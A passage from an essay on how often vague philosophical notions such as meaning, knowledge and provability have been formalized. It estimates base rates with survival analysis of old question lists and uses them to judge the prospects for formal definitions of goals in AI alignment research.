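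The philosopher W. V. O. Quine doubted that there is always a fact about what a word means. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "attached part of a rabbit" fits just as well, because the two are always present together. To decide between them, the linguist could point to the ears and then the feet, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But a "yes" would not settle it, because the words the linguist translates as "the same as" could instead mean "part of the same animal as". Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers say and do, with nothing further to make one of them correct.

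If Quine was right, people who look for an exact theory of what words mean are partly looking for something that doesn't exist, though many philosophers resist this conclusion. Quine also rejected the distinction between sentences that are true because of their meaning, such as "All bachelors are unmarried", and sentences that are true because of how the world is. *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (Chalmers, 2015) reports a 2009 survey in which 65% of philosophers accepted the distinction or leaned towards it, and 27% leaned the other way.

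Language models have changed the practical question more than the philosophical one. Their developers didn't build in Montague's rules or any other theory of meaning, yet the models translate, summarise and follow instructions well. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate one islander's messages. When the other islander meets a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words with actual sticks or bears.

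Current models would give sensible advice about the bear, which counts against the prediction that a lack of meaning would show up in this way. Many are also trained on images, so the argument no longer describes them exactly. But their abilities haven't settled what meaning is. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) locates much of a word's meaning in its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) suggests that a model's words could refer to things through the history of how people used those words in the text it learned from. Both replies draw on theories of meaning that are decades older than the models, and philosophers who already disagreed about those theories can disagree about the models for the same reasons.

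### Knowledge

A person who correctly guesses how a coin will land has a true belief but doesn't know how it will land. Philosophers have therefore looked for conditions that separate knowledge from lucky guesses, and the best-known proposal is that a belief must be both true and justified to count as knowledge.

In 1963, Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples to the view that knowledge is justified true belief. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it, and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job, and by chance he also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but he doesn't seem to know it, since it is true only by luck.

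Smith reasoned from a false belief, that Jones would get the job, so one repair requires that knowledge not be inferred from anything false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* describes a case this repair doesn't rule out. James looks at a field and believes there is a dog in it. He is looking at a robot that nobody could tell from a real dog by sight, but a real dog is hidden a few feet away. James trusted his eyes and didn't infer his belief from anything, yet it is again true by luck.

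Another repair requires that the person wouldn't hold the belief if it were false. James's belief then doesn't count as knowledge, because he would still believe in the dog if only the robot were there. But this requirement also seems to exclude some real knowledge. Someone who drops a rubbish bag down a chute normally knows that it will soon be in the basement, although they would believe this even if the bag had caught on something halfway down.

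Philosophers have continued to propose conditions and counterexamples, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no analysis of knowledge is widely accepted. Some, including Timothy Williamson, think knowledge can't be broken down into simpler parts. In a 2020 survey of philosophers in general, not just specialists, 24% still favoured justified true belief, 32% another analysis and 31% no analysis.

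People have been failing to define knowledge for well over two thousand years if the count starts with Plato, or for about eighty if it starts with the search for exact conditions, which *Justified True Belief* (Verhaegh, 2025) traces to British philosophers of the 1940s and 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a "convenient fiction" that philosophers had for centuries widely accepted the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, and says that its critics were the first to state it clearly, in the twentieth century. Long before that, in about 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara gave a counterexample in which travellers see a mirage, take it for water, and by luck find real water under a rock at the same spot.

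Logicians and computer scientists have done better with a different definition. Jaakko Hintikka proposed in 1962 that a person knows something if it is true in every situation consistent with their information. This makes it possible to define common knowledge exactly. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose two generals will attack only together and can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may catch. Whoever sends the last message can't know whether it arrived, so no number of messages can make the plan common knowledge. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved results of this kind about computer networks. But Hintikka's definition implies that everyone knows all the logical consequences of what they know. It also gives no criterion for when evidence is good enough to rule out a situation, which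 was the original difficulty.

### Replacing the question

Attempts to answer a vague question can end in an agreed formal definition, several competing ones, a narrower question that people can answer, or the conclusion that the question was ill-posed. One subject can produce more than one of these outcomes.

| Outcome | A clear example | Examples from the unsettled subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Formalized with agreement | Effective procedures, by Turing | Truth in formal languages |
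| Several formal rivals | Rational choice | Theories of sentence meaning |
| Replaced by a narrower question | Telegraph messages, by Shannon's theory of information | Common knowledge; the brain activity that accompanies experience |
| Dropped as ill-posed | The "vital force" that was supposed to make matter alive | Meaning, if Quine was right; consciousness, if Leahy's suspicion is correct |

Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, argues that definite progress on ancient philosophical problems has nearly always come from replacing the original riddle, Q, with a narrower scientific or mathematical question, Q′. A good Q′ must capture enough of Q that nobody who later discusses Q can easily ignore the answer, and it must be precise enough that people can see which experiments or theorems would count as progress. For example, Aaronson replaces the question of free will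 with how well an outside observer could predict a person's choices without destroying the person's brain.

Aaronson's favourite precedent is Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. Turing called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and asked instead whether a computer could pass for a human in typed conversation. Aaronson wrote that if a computer did this very well, it would be hard to see what more science could say in support of machine intelligence. In 2025, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* reported that judges who chatted with a person and with the model GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time. People still argue about whether such models think. Aaronson's account roughly predicts this, since it allows philosophers to go on debating for centuries how the original question (Q) relates to its replacement (Q′).

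Whether people have succeeded in formalizing meaning depends on what counts as success. If success requires general agreement on the original question, they have failed, because there is no accepted account of what connects words to things. They have succeeded if a good Q′ is enough, since Tarski and Montague turned the question of how sentences get their meaning from their parts into a field with theorems, textbooks and steady results. And if Quine was right, part of the question has no answer, so the lack of an accepted answer to that part isn't a failure.

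People who compare successes with failures need to judge both by the same rule. Aaronson's list of successful replacements includes computability, information theory and Bayesian causal networks, which are among the optimists' best examples. A strict critic who rejects Montague's work because it leaves out what "student" means must also reject Shannon's, which leaves out what any message means. The optimists then keep computation but lose much of the rest of their list. A more generous rule lets them keep the whole list and add meaning and perhaps knowledge, but "success" then no longer implies that people got what they originally wanted.

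A good Q′ may not be enough for alignment. It can meet Aaronson's two conditions and still leave out part of the original question, which is harmless if the aim is to learn something new, but not if the definition has to be a True Name.

### The failures are selected too

A strong reply from optimists is that critics hand-pick their examples too. The point that people stop calling a subject philosophy once they can settle its questions goes back at least to Russell's *The Value of Philosophy* (1912). Astronomy had left philosophy this way, and so, more recently, had psychology. The questions without definite answers form "the residue which is called philosophy". But Russell thought this only partly explained why philosophy's questions remain unsettled, and that some would stay unanswerable unless human minds became very different.

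Chalmers argues that philosophers have not converged on true answers to the big questions as much as mathematicians and natural scientists have on theirs. The evidence includes the 2009 survey, which went to about 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments and received replies from about 47% of them. Only one of the 30 questions had an answer with more than 80% support, which was that there is a real external world and scepticism about it is wrong. The leading answer had less than 60% support on 23 questions. Several of the questions concern the mind, meaning and knowledge.

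| Question | Leading answer | Next answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the mind physical? | Yes, 57% | No, 27% | 16% |
| What is truth? | Correspondence to the facts, 51% | Nothing deeper than Tarski's "snow is white" pattern, 25% | 24% |
| Does a name mean only the thing it names? | Yes, 34% | No, it also has a sense, 29% | 37% |
| Does the standard for "knowing" vary with the conversation? | Yes, 40% | No, 31% | 29% |

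When the organisers repeated the questions at comparable departments in 2020, no answer gained or lost more than 7.5 percentage points relative to the alternatives.

These figures don't rule out selection bias, because people tend to call a question big partly because they disagree about it. Chalmers acknowledges this and suggests tracking the questions on an old list instead. David Hilbert published 23 mathematical problems in 1900, and by Chalmers's count in 2015, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Russell's 1912 book, *The Problems of Philosophy*, provides a comparable list. Philosophers haven't reached universal agreement on any of its problems, and they have come close on almost none.

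This comparison is much fairer, since the problems were chosen before anyone knew their outcomes. But it mostly compares precise problems with vague questions, so it is weak evidence of how often vague questions become precise. A partial exception is Hilbert's sixth problem, which was to find axioms for the parts of physics where mathematics matters, including probability. Kolmogorov supplied the axioms for probability 33 years later. Russell's list also excludes subjects that had become sciences before 1912, so it shows only what happened to the questions that remained.

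Chalmers accepts that departures explain some of the difference, but sees two limits to this explanation. First, the new sciences often left the original question unanswered. Psychology hasn't done much to settle how mind and body are related, and linguistics hasn't settled the deepest questions about meaning. Second, even if philosophy looks bad because its solved problems become part of other fields, something must explain why these particular problems stayed, and Chalmers finds it implausible that this was just luck.

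Chalmers suggests that philosophers keep disagreeing partly because their arguments nearly always have a premise that an opponent can reject without giving up much. For example, Aaronson's argument against IIT relied on the premise that a grid of logic gates isn't conscious, and Tononi rejected that premise. A mathematician can't reject an axiom so easily, nor can a physicist ignore an observation that others have repeated many times. Chalmers considers several deeper explanations, including that some questions have no objective answer and that the two sides use words differently, but concludes that nobody yet knows what makes these questions special.

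*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) adds that philosophers are reluctant to take one another's findings for granted. Like scientists, they divide large questions into small ones, but then they can't easily combine the answers. An agreed definition would help because people could build on it without reopening the argument behind it.

Stoljar (2017), in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, thinks philosophy's record is better than it looks, because people confuse a lasting topic with a lasting question. Descartes's argument that the mind can't be physical relied on the view that matter is just extension in space. Later scientists and philosophers rejected that view, so the argument fails, and Stoljar considers Descartes's version of the mind–body problem solved.

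Stoljar's other main example is Hume's problem of induction, which has the form of three claims that can't all be true:

- Reasonable beliefs about matters of fact either come from perception or follow logically from what people perceive.
- Beliefs about the future do neither.
- Some beliefs about the future are reasonable, such as the belief that I will have dinner tonight.

Philosophers now generally reject the first claim, because evidence can make a conclusion reasonable without guaranteeing it. Stoljar thinks many philosophical problems have this form, and people often solve them by giving up a supposed limit on what can be true or reasonable.

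An obvious objection is that a new problem replaces the old one. Philosophers still ask how the mind fits into the physical world, though they no longer think of matter as Descartes did. Stoljar answers that every field works this way, and that a historian who explains the Second World War by the First has made progress even though someone can then ask what caused the First. A critical reply, also titled *Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, argues that Stoljar avoids the detailed historical evidence and that some controversies about the mind are essentially the same as in the seventeenth century.

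Even if Stoljar is right, philosophers solved these two problems by finding a false assumption, without needing a formal definition of consciousness or of good reasoning from experience. Both solutions are therefore examples of deconfusion. They give some support to the modest hope that alignment researchers can stop reasoning badly about agents and goals, but little to the hope of finding a True Name for either.

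## What a fair base rate would be

Nobody has counted attempts at formalization, but researchers have measured how long mathematicians take to settle conjectures. Their work shows how to do such a count and where it goes wrong. Applying the same method to a few old lists of vaguer questions gives a rough base rate that depends heavily on what counts as success.

### Rules for a fair count

The list of questions should date from before anyone knew the answers. People who write a list today will probably include computation, because Turing succeeded, and probably won't think of Lewin's topological psychology.

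The list also has to stay the same once counting begins. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, keeps a set of open mathematical problems and logs its changes to them. In 2026 it removed one problem because it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough for its program to check. That was sensible for a test of AI systems, but dropping a question from a study of base rates because it has started to look hopeless would reintroduce survivorship bias.

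A fair base rate requires defining success before scoring any cases, because the definition can change the result even when the questions are fairly exact. Most of the problems on Hilbert's 1900 list are precise, yet by the ratings in the Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (2026), the number resolved ranges from 7 to 19 of the 23, depending on whether partial and "complicated" cases count.

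The count should also record how much work people did on each question. If everyone ignored a question for fifty years, the time it stayed open is little evidence of how hard it is. This is the most difficult rule to follow, because historians can usually find out when someone asked a question but not how many people then tried to answer it.

Finally, the count should include questions that are still open as censored cases, which is how medical researchers normally treat patients who are still alive when a study ends.

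### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier's 1958 method estimates what share of cases are still open after a given time, using each case only for as long as someone has observed it.

| Question | Years since someone asked it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Answered in year 10 |
| B | 20 | Still open |
| C | 30 | Answered in year 30 |
| D | 50 | Still open |
| E | 80 | Still open |

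The success rate is 2 in 5, or 40%, if the historian counts the open questions as failures, and 100% if the historian leaves them out.

The Kaplan–Meier method works forward from year 0. All five questions were open just before year 10, when someone answered A, so four fifths remained open. B leaves the count after year 20, because nobody knows yet what will happen to it later. Three questions were therefore under observation just before year 30, when someone answered C, and two thirds of them remained open. The estimated share still open after 30 years is 4/5 × 2/3, or about 53%, which means that about 47% of such questions get an answer within 30 years. In general,

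S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ)

where S(t) is the share still open after t years, nᵢ is the number of questions under observation just before a year in which someone answered at least one, and dᵢ is the number answered in that year. The product runs over all such years up to t.

The method assumes that the questions that leave observation early are no easier or harder than the rest. This would be false if, say, people today ask harder questions than people did a century ago. The end of the curve is also unreliable, because few old questions remain by then. If someone had answered E in year 80, it would have been the only question left under observation, and the estimated share still open would have dropped from 53% to zero.

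### How long conjectures take

*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal 2020) reports a study of this kind by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. In 2014 the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians had proposed and settled each one. In 2020 it updated its records for the conjectures whose status had changed, then applied the Kaplan–Meier method.

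An exponential curve fits the results closely, which means that an open conjecture has about the same chance of being settled each year, however long it has been open. The fitted half-life is 117 years, which Bergal rounds to "about 100". The fit leaves out the last point, at 750 years, because the estimated share of conjectures still open was zero, which has no logarithm.

Bergal says the half-life applies only to conjectures that people remember as notable, and lists several possible biases. People may have forgotten old conjectures that nobody solved, which would make the true half-life longer. Because difficulty helps make a conjecture famous, they may also have forgotten conjectures that somebody solved quickly, which would make it shorter. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The group did follow one of the rules for part of the period, because it fixed its list in 2014 and could then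 watch what happened until 2020, but those six years are a small part of the centuries the curve covers.

A *New Scientist* article prompted an earlier study of similar data. The article gave even odds that someone would solve the P versus NP problem by 2024. This problem asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The estimate was based on how long 18 famous problems had taken, and a reader complained that the sample included only solved problems. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, tried to correct this by including open conjectures. They took about 160 conjectures from Wikipedia and found exact dates for 144, of which 60 were settled and 84 were open.

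Hisano and Sornette also allowed for the growing number of conjectures. The rate at which new ones appeared had been rising by about 2% a year, roughly in line with the world's population, so a complete list would consist largely of young conjectures. Wikipedia's list had too few of these, and they concluded that many were missing, probably because a conjecture becomes famous only after it has gone unsolved for a while. They therefore left out all waits of under 20 years. They then simulated catalogues of conjectures to find the distribution of waits that best matched the real catalogue. A constant 1% chance of being solved each year fitted well.

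| Study | Half-life | Average wait | Chance of a proof within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergal | 117 years | 169 years | 11% |
| Hisano and Sornette | 69 years | 100 years | 18% |

Both studies give a figure of about 100 years, but one is a half-life and the other is an average. An exponential curve's long tail pulls its average well above its half-life, so the results differ more than they first seem to.

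Other distributions fitted Hisano and Sornette's data about as well as the exponential one, including a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. Its half-life is almost the same, 67 years, but it leaves about 10% of conjectures open after three centuries, compared with 5% on the exponential curve. Hisano and Sornette write that mathematics has changed too much, and the data are too few, for a meaningful conclusion. The growth of the field alone makes calendar years misleading. If the number of mathematicians rises by 2% a year, half of all the work they do in a century falls in its last 28 years.

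They nevertheless offered a best guess of 41% that someone would solve P versus NP by 2024, and nobody did. Their rate of 1% a year does give 41% for the 53 years between 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, and 2024. But by 2012 the problem had already been open for 41 of those years. At the same rate, the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 years was only about 11%, or about 13% if the number of mathematicians grew by 2% a year. The same mistake is easy to make with alignment. People with a deadline need the chance that a question still open today will be answered in the time left, which can be much lower than the share of all questions that have ever been answered.

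### Why conjectures say little about vague questions

Bergal suggests using these figures for open theoretical problems in AI only to the extent that those problems resemble mathematical ones, and many don't. A conjecture is precise from the day someone states it, so the time measured begins after the formalization is finished. Cook could pose P versus NP only because Turing had defined computation and later researchers had agreed on what it means for a program to be fast. Neither study counts the decades people spent on those definitions.

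Conjectures also have a clear end. Mathematicians agree that Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s. The Kaplan–Meier method requires a date for each answer, but people disagree about whether vague questions, such as what probability is, have been answered at all. People also rarely drop a conjecture as ill-posed or replace it with a narrower question, which are two of the most common ways for a vague question to end.

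So these half-lives are not evidence of how long a formalization takes. Both studies were also done before AI systems settled conjectures in 2025 and 2026.

The three lists of vaguer questions below date from 1880, 1946 and 2007, and their authors could not have known the outcomes. Nobody seems to have published scores for these lists, so the scores here are the author's own, using two definitions of success. The strict definition requires specialists to agree that a single mathematical definition captures the notion people originally asked about. The lenient one requires only that specialists use a mathematical theory of a central part of that notion, and that the theory was developed after the list appeared. Turing's definition of an effective procedure passes the strict test, while Shannon's theory of information, which leaves out what messages mean, passes only the lenient one.

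### Du Bois-Reymond's riddles

In 1880 the German physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond told the Berlin Academy of Sciences that there were seven "world riddles". He thought people would never solve three of them: the nature of matter and force, the origin of motion, and the origin of sensation and consciousness. He was undecided about free will and thought the other three were difficult but soluble.

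| Riddle | Does an answer need a formalization? | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature of matter and force | Yes | No | Yes |
| Origin of motion | No | – | – |
| Origin of life | No | – | – |
| Apparent design in nature | No | – | – |
| Origin of sensation and consciousness | Yes | No | No |
| Rational thought and the origin of speech | Partly | No | Yes |
| Free will | Yes | No | No |

Three of the riddles are about causes. Someone could explain what first set matter in motion, or how chemistry produced the first cells, without a new mathematical definition. The riddle of apparent design already had an answer in words, since Darwin had published the theory of natural selection 21 years earlier.

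Matter and force are harder to score. By the mid-1970s physicists had the Standard Model, an extremely accurate theory of particles and of every known force except gravity. That is a clear success on the lenient definition, but it would not have satisfied du Bois-Reymond. He knew that physicists could describe how matter moves and wanted to know what it is, which the Standard Model doesn't explain.

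Rational thought counts as a lenient success because Turing's analysis of a person calculating covers one central kind of reasoning, though it leaves out most others. Consciousness fails both tests because specialists have several formal theories but haven't agreed to use any of them. Free will fails too. Aaronson's replacement question, about how well an outsider could predict a person's choices, is exact enough to work on, but few specialists have taken it up.

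A generous scorer can get a much higher rate than this. The zoologist Haeckel (1900), in *The Nature of the Problem*, reviewed the same seven riddles and held that only one remained, the "problem of substance". On that view, people had disposed of most of the list within twenty years. But Haeckel reached this count by adopting a philosophy in which the other riddles don't arise, so they remain open for anyone who rejects it.

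### Gödel's hopes for provability and definability

In 1946, at a conference for Princeton University's bicentenary, Kurt Gödel used the successful formalization of computability to argue that other notions could be formalized too. Alignment researchers now argue in almost exactly the same way. Gödel said that computability has an "absolute" definition, one that doesn't depend on the choice of formal language. *Inner Models from Extended Logics* (Kennedy, Magidor and Väänänen, 2020) quotes him as saying that this "should encourage one to expect the same thing" for definability and for demonstrability, meaning what people can prove by any sound means.

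An exact definition of a notion like computation normally lets someone build a new case that the definition misses. Gödel called it "a kind of miracle" that this doesn't happen with Turing's definition, and he had good reason to be impressed. To try to build such a case, one can list all of Turing's machines and define a function whose value at n is one more than the output of machine number n when given n. No machine on the list can compute that function, since its value at n differs from machine n's output. But a person can't compute it either, because some machines run forever without producing an output and no method can always tell which, so the function isn't a case that Turing's definition misses.

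Provability has not been successfully formalized in the same way. Koellner explains the difficulty in *On the Question of Absolute Undecidability* (2009). Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent, precisely specified system of axioms for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Yet anyone who has good reason to trust the axioms has good reason to believe that they are consistent. People can therefore always justify something that the system can't prove, so any precise definition of "provable by any sound means" seems bound to leave something out.

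Gödel hoped to get round this with an endless series of stronger axioms, now called large cardinal axioms, which assert that there are infinite sets too big for the standard axioms to yield. He thought the series might settle every question about sets. His test case was the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel had shown that the standard axioms can't refute it, and in 1963 Paul Cohen showed that they can't prove it.

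The programme did very well on simpler questions. In 1925 Nikolai Luzin asked whether every set of real numbers in a certain large family has a well-defined length, and wrote that "one will never know". Large cardinal axioms imply that the answer is yes. Koellner calls the programme a complete success, in a precise sense, for questions "below" the continuum hypothesis, but the known large cardinal axioms don't settle the hypothesis itself.

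None of this defines provability. Mathematicians got new axioms and good arguments for them, but no agreed account of what counts as a good argument for an axiom. Leach-Krouse (2013), in *Conceptions of Absolute Provability*, concludes that the notion is "in a certain sense ineffable", though people can still study it with formal methods. Clarke-Doane, in *What is Absolute Undecidability?*, still asks what it could mean for a statement to lie beyond all justified axioms. Provability therefore fails on both definitions of success, though its failure on the lenient one is arguable because the programme that Gödel's analogy inspired has been so productive.

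Formalizing definability went better. *On the Optimality of the HOD Dichotomy* (Goldberg, Osinski and Poveda, 2024) begins with the paradox that seems to rule out any definition of definability. Ordinals are numbers that continue the sequence 0, 1, 2, 3... into the infinite. There are more ordinals than possible definitions, so some ordinals have no definition, and one of these must be the least. But the phrase "the least undefinable ordinal" defines that ordinal.

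Gödel avoided the paradox by allowing definitions to mention any ordinals, which makes every ordinal trivially definable. Set theorists call sets definable in this way "ordinal definable", and Kennedy (2021) says the notion has been fruitful. John Myhill and Dana Scott published much of the early theory in 1971, and Goldberg and colleagues are among those who still prove theorems about it.

Ordinal definability isn't quite what Gödel asked for, however. Ordinary people would not say they can define an infinite number just because they are allowed to name it. It is also less stable than computability. Cohen's method of adding new sets to a mathematical universe can change which sets are ordinal definable, but never which functions a Turing machine can compute. *On Formalism Freeness* (2013) proposed another way to carry out Gödel's idea: build up a universe from definable sets and see whether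 the result depends on the logic used for the definitions. When Kennedy and colleagues did this with many logics, several very different ones gave the same universe, which is some of the independence Gödel wanted, but others gave new universes. Definability therefore counts as a success only by a lenient standard.

These two cases deserve more weight than two cases usually would. Gödel understood computability as well as anyone alive, and he picked these notions because they seemed most like it. Both belonged to logic, which already had exact tools. Eighty years later, neither has a definition as good as Turing's definition of computability, which is a reason to doubt that "agent" or "goal" will get one because they too resemble computation.

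### DARPA's challenges

In September 2007, DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited proposals for its 23 "Mathematical Challenges" (DARPA, 2007), the same number as Hilbert's problems. The agency hoped the results would end up "dramatically revolutionizing mathematics" (Government Executive, *Contracting for Mathematical Genius*, 2008). It also wanted techniques to meet the Defense Department's long-term needs (Durusau, *23 Mathematical Challenges*, 2012).

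*DARPA Mathematical Challenges* (2008) gives the full wording of the challenges. Three are precise conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis. Most of the others require new methods, such as ways to model foams and gels or to handle games with very many players. A method can succeed without defining anything, so those challenges don't belong in this count. Four of the challenges come close to requiring a formalization.

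| Challenge | What it calls for | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A predictive mathematical theory of the brain | No | No |
| 15 | A distance between genomes that reflects "biological utility" | No | No |
| 16 | Principles for biology that cover robustness, modularity, evolvability and variability | No | Yes |
| 23 | The fundamental laws of biology | No | No |

Challenge 16 passes the lenient test because biologists have usable definitions of some of these notions. In 2008 Andreas Wagner defined the robustness of an RNA molecule by how many single mutations leave its folded shape unchanged, and its evolvability by how many new shapes lie one mutation away. With these definitions he could show when robust molecules are also more evolvable, a combination that had seemed contradictory. This is good work, but it covers only two of the four notions for one kind of molecule, and DARPA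 had asked for something as general as thermodynamics.

For challenge 15, biologists have many ways to measure how far apart two genomes are, but no standard one that reflects what the differences do for the organism. DARPA expected challenge 23 to remain open for a century, so it is not surprising that the challenge is still unsolved after 19 years.

The journal Science published a better-known list in 2005, of 125 things scientists didn't know. It is of little use here because the editors wanted questions that scientists had "a good shot" at answering within 25 years, or at least knew how to approach, and usually nobody knows how to approach a vague question. Nearly all of the 25 questions they highlighted are about facts or mechanisms, such as how a skin cell can become a nerve cell. The clearest candidate for a formalization is the biological basis of consciousness, which is already on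 du Bois-Reymond's list.

### The range

The three lists contain ten questions that need a formalization, at least in part.

| List | Questions | Strict successes | Lenient successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du Bois-Reymond, 1880 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Gödel, 1946 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| DARPA, 2007 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 0 (0%) | 4 (40%) |

The base rate is therefore somewhere between 0% and 40% on a sample of ten, depending mostly on how success is defined. The small sample also adds considerable uncertainty. Even if the true strict rate were 26%, ten independent questions would produce no successes about one time in twenty. Four successes in ten are compatible with any lenient rate from about 12% to 74%.

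Strict success is possible despite the zero, since Turing achieved it. A common correction, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before calculating the rate. This gives 1 in 12 (about 8%) on the strict definition and 5 in 12 (about 42%) on the lenient one.

Individual scores could easily go the other way. A reader who counts large cardinals as a success, but not Wagner's molecules, would still have four lenient successes. Counting both would give five, or four if the reader also rejected Turing's analysis as an account of rational thought. The strict count could also include the part of Hilbert's sixth problem that asked for axioms of probability. If Kolmogorov's axioms count as a full answer, the strict rate becomes 1 in 11.

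The choice of lists is a more serious weakness. The lists were written before the outcomes were known, but anyone who picks three old lists today knows the outcomes, which defeats the purpose of the first rule. Du Bois-Reymond's list is famous partly because he said that some of its riddles would never be solved, so it probably contains an unusually large share of hopeless questions. Gödel had the opposite bias. A better study would take every such list from, say, 1850 to 1950 and have several people score the questions independently.

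The simple percentages also treat open questions as failures. The Kaplan–Meier method instead counts them as unsolved so far, but it needs a date for each lenient success. The dates are 1936 for rational thought (a wait of 56 years), about 1975 for matter and force (about 95 years), 1971 for definability (25 years) and 2008 for the biological notions (1 year). The other three DARPA challenges are still open after 19 years, provability after 80, and consciousness and free will after 146.

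| Years since the list appeared | Estimated share with a lenient success |
|---|---|
| 20 | 10% |
| 30 | 25% |
| 60 | 40% |
| 100 | 60% |

These figures are fairly hopeful for someone who can wait, but someone who needs a definition within 20 years has much less reason for hope. The 10% comes entirely from Wagner's work. It would rise to 20% if the theory of definability were dated from Gödel's 1946 lecture instead of from 1971. Under the strict definition, every entry in the table would be zero.

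None of these figures is adjusted for effort, because nobody has recorded it. A few dozen logicians developed the theory of ordinal definability, while thousands of scientists and philosophers have worked on consciousness. If the total amount of work matters more than the time elapsed, a well-funded field could move faster than these lists suggest, but the failure to formalize consciousness is also more discouraging.

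## How far the base rate should lower confidence in alignment

A success rate for a whole century is of little use to someone who needs to know how likely people are to formalize a notion such as "goal" before a deadline, and how likely the result is to make an AI system safer.

### From a half-life to a deadline

If the chance of success is the same every year, a half-life of H years gives this chance of success within t years:

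P = 1 − 2^(−t/H)

If the half-life is 100 years, a round figure close to the one Bergal found for famous conjectures, the chance of success is about 2% in 3 years and 7% in 10. If the work goes ten times faster than it used to, each year counts as ten, and the chances rise to about 19% and 50%. These figures are only illustrations, because conjectures are precise problems and vague questions may behave quite differently. The table shows how much the chances depend on the half-life.

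| Half-life | 3 years | 10 years | 3 years, ten times faster | 10 years, ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 4% | 13% | 34% | 75% |
| 100 years | 2% | 7% | 19% | 50% |
| 200 years | 1% | 3% | 10% | 29% |
| 400 years | 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 16% |

The three old lists of vague questions give a rough idea of which row to use. Under the lenient definition, which counts a useful theory of a central part of the notion as a success, about 60% of the questions had a success within 100 years. That corresponds to a half-life of about 75 years and a 9% chance of success in ten years.

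On the strict definition there were no successes, so the lists give only a lower limit on the half-life. The ten questions have been open for a combined 820 years (four for 146 years, two for 80 and four for 19). If the half-life were 190 years, the chance of no successes in that time would be 5%. The strict half-life is therefore probably longer than 190 years, which puts the chance of success within ten years below 4%. A True Name has to hold up under extreme optimization, so it is closer to the strict definition than to the lenient one.

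The formula also assumes that every notion will eventually be formalized. Some notions may have no formal theory to find, and "crab" probably has none. Someone who thinks half of all vague notions are like this, and who estimates the half-life from the rest, should halve every number in the table.

### From a definition to a safer system

Even if researchers publish an exact theory of goals in time, it will make AI safer only if it describes the right notion and applies to the systems that developers actually build.

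A theory of a concept close to the one needed may not be enough, because an AI that pursues something close to the intended goal may behave well in ordinary situations and badly in extreme ones. Safety probably also requires several definitions at once, such as the five that Wentworth named. If each had an independent 50% chance of being well defined in time, the chance of getting all five would be about 3%. If one insight with a 50% chance of arriving in time would produce all five, the chance would be 50%. The definitions are probably partly linked, since a theory of goals would need some account of world models, and this would put the chance between those two figures.

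In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, doubted mainly whether a theory would apply to real systems. He had found no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms for an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in it. Nobody seemed to have done so even with Solomonoff's method or AIXI.

Dewey saw several reasons to expect the same of later theories. The exact version might need too much computation, and an approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive. The theory's concepts might also fit real systems badly. For example, someone might be able to describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff's method and still learn nothing about how the network works or might fail.

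Soares replied that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field was already using, such as penalizing complicated hypotheses and searching through possible moves. He considered the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes a better example of useful theory. People can use such a theory to choose their tools and judge their progress without running it. Machine learning researchers, for instance, use Bayesian arguments to justify a method even when the full Bayesian calculation is too large to carry out.

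Soares also warned that small mistakes early in a design can be very hard to undo. His example was the programming language C, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. That choice was still a major source of security flaws decades later.

Soares is right that theory can guide design, and Solomonoff's theory may yet have a more direct use. In 2025 Peter Bloem found that a model predicts text better if it first trains on the output of random computations, an idea close to Solomonoff's.

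But guidance helps only if a designer can follow it. In much of the early work in agent foundations, researchers pictured an AI with a short, readable decision procedure that people could separate from its model of the world. Developers of language models don't write either part. Training produces both, mixed together in one network, so developers have no obvious place to put a theory of good decisions. Such a theory might still help them decide what to reward and what to test.

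Dewey gave about a 20% chance that a mature theory would significantly help people build aligned AI, then lowered it to about 10% to allow for other research that might make the theory unnecessary.

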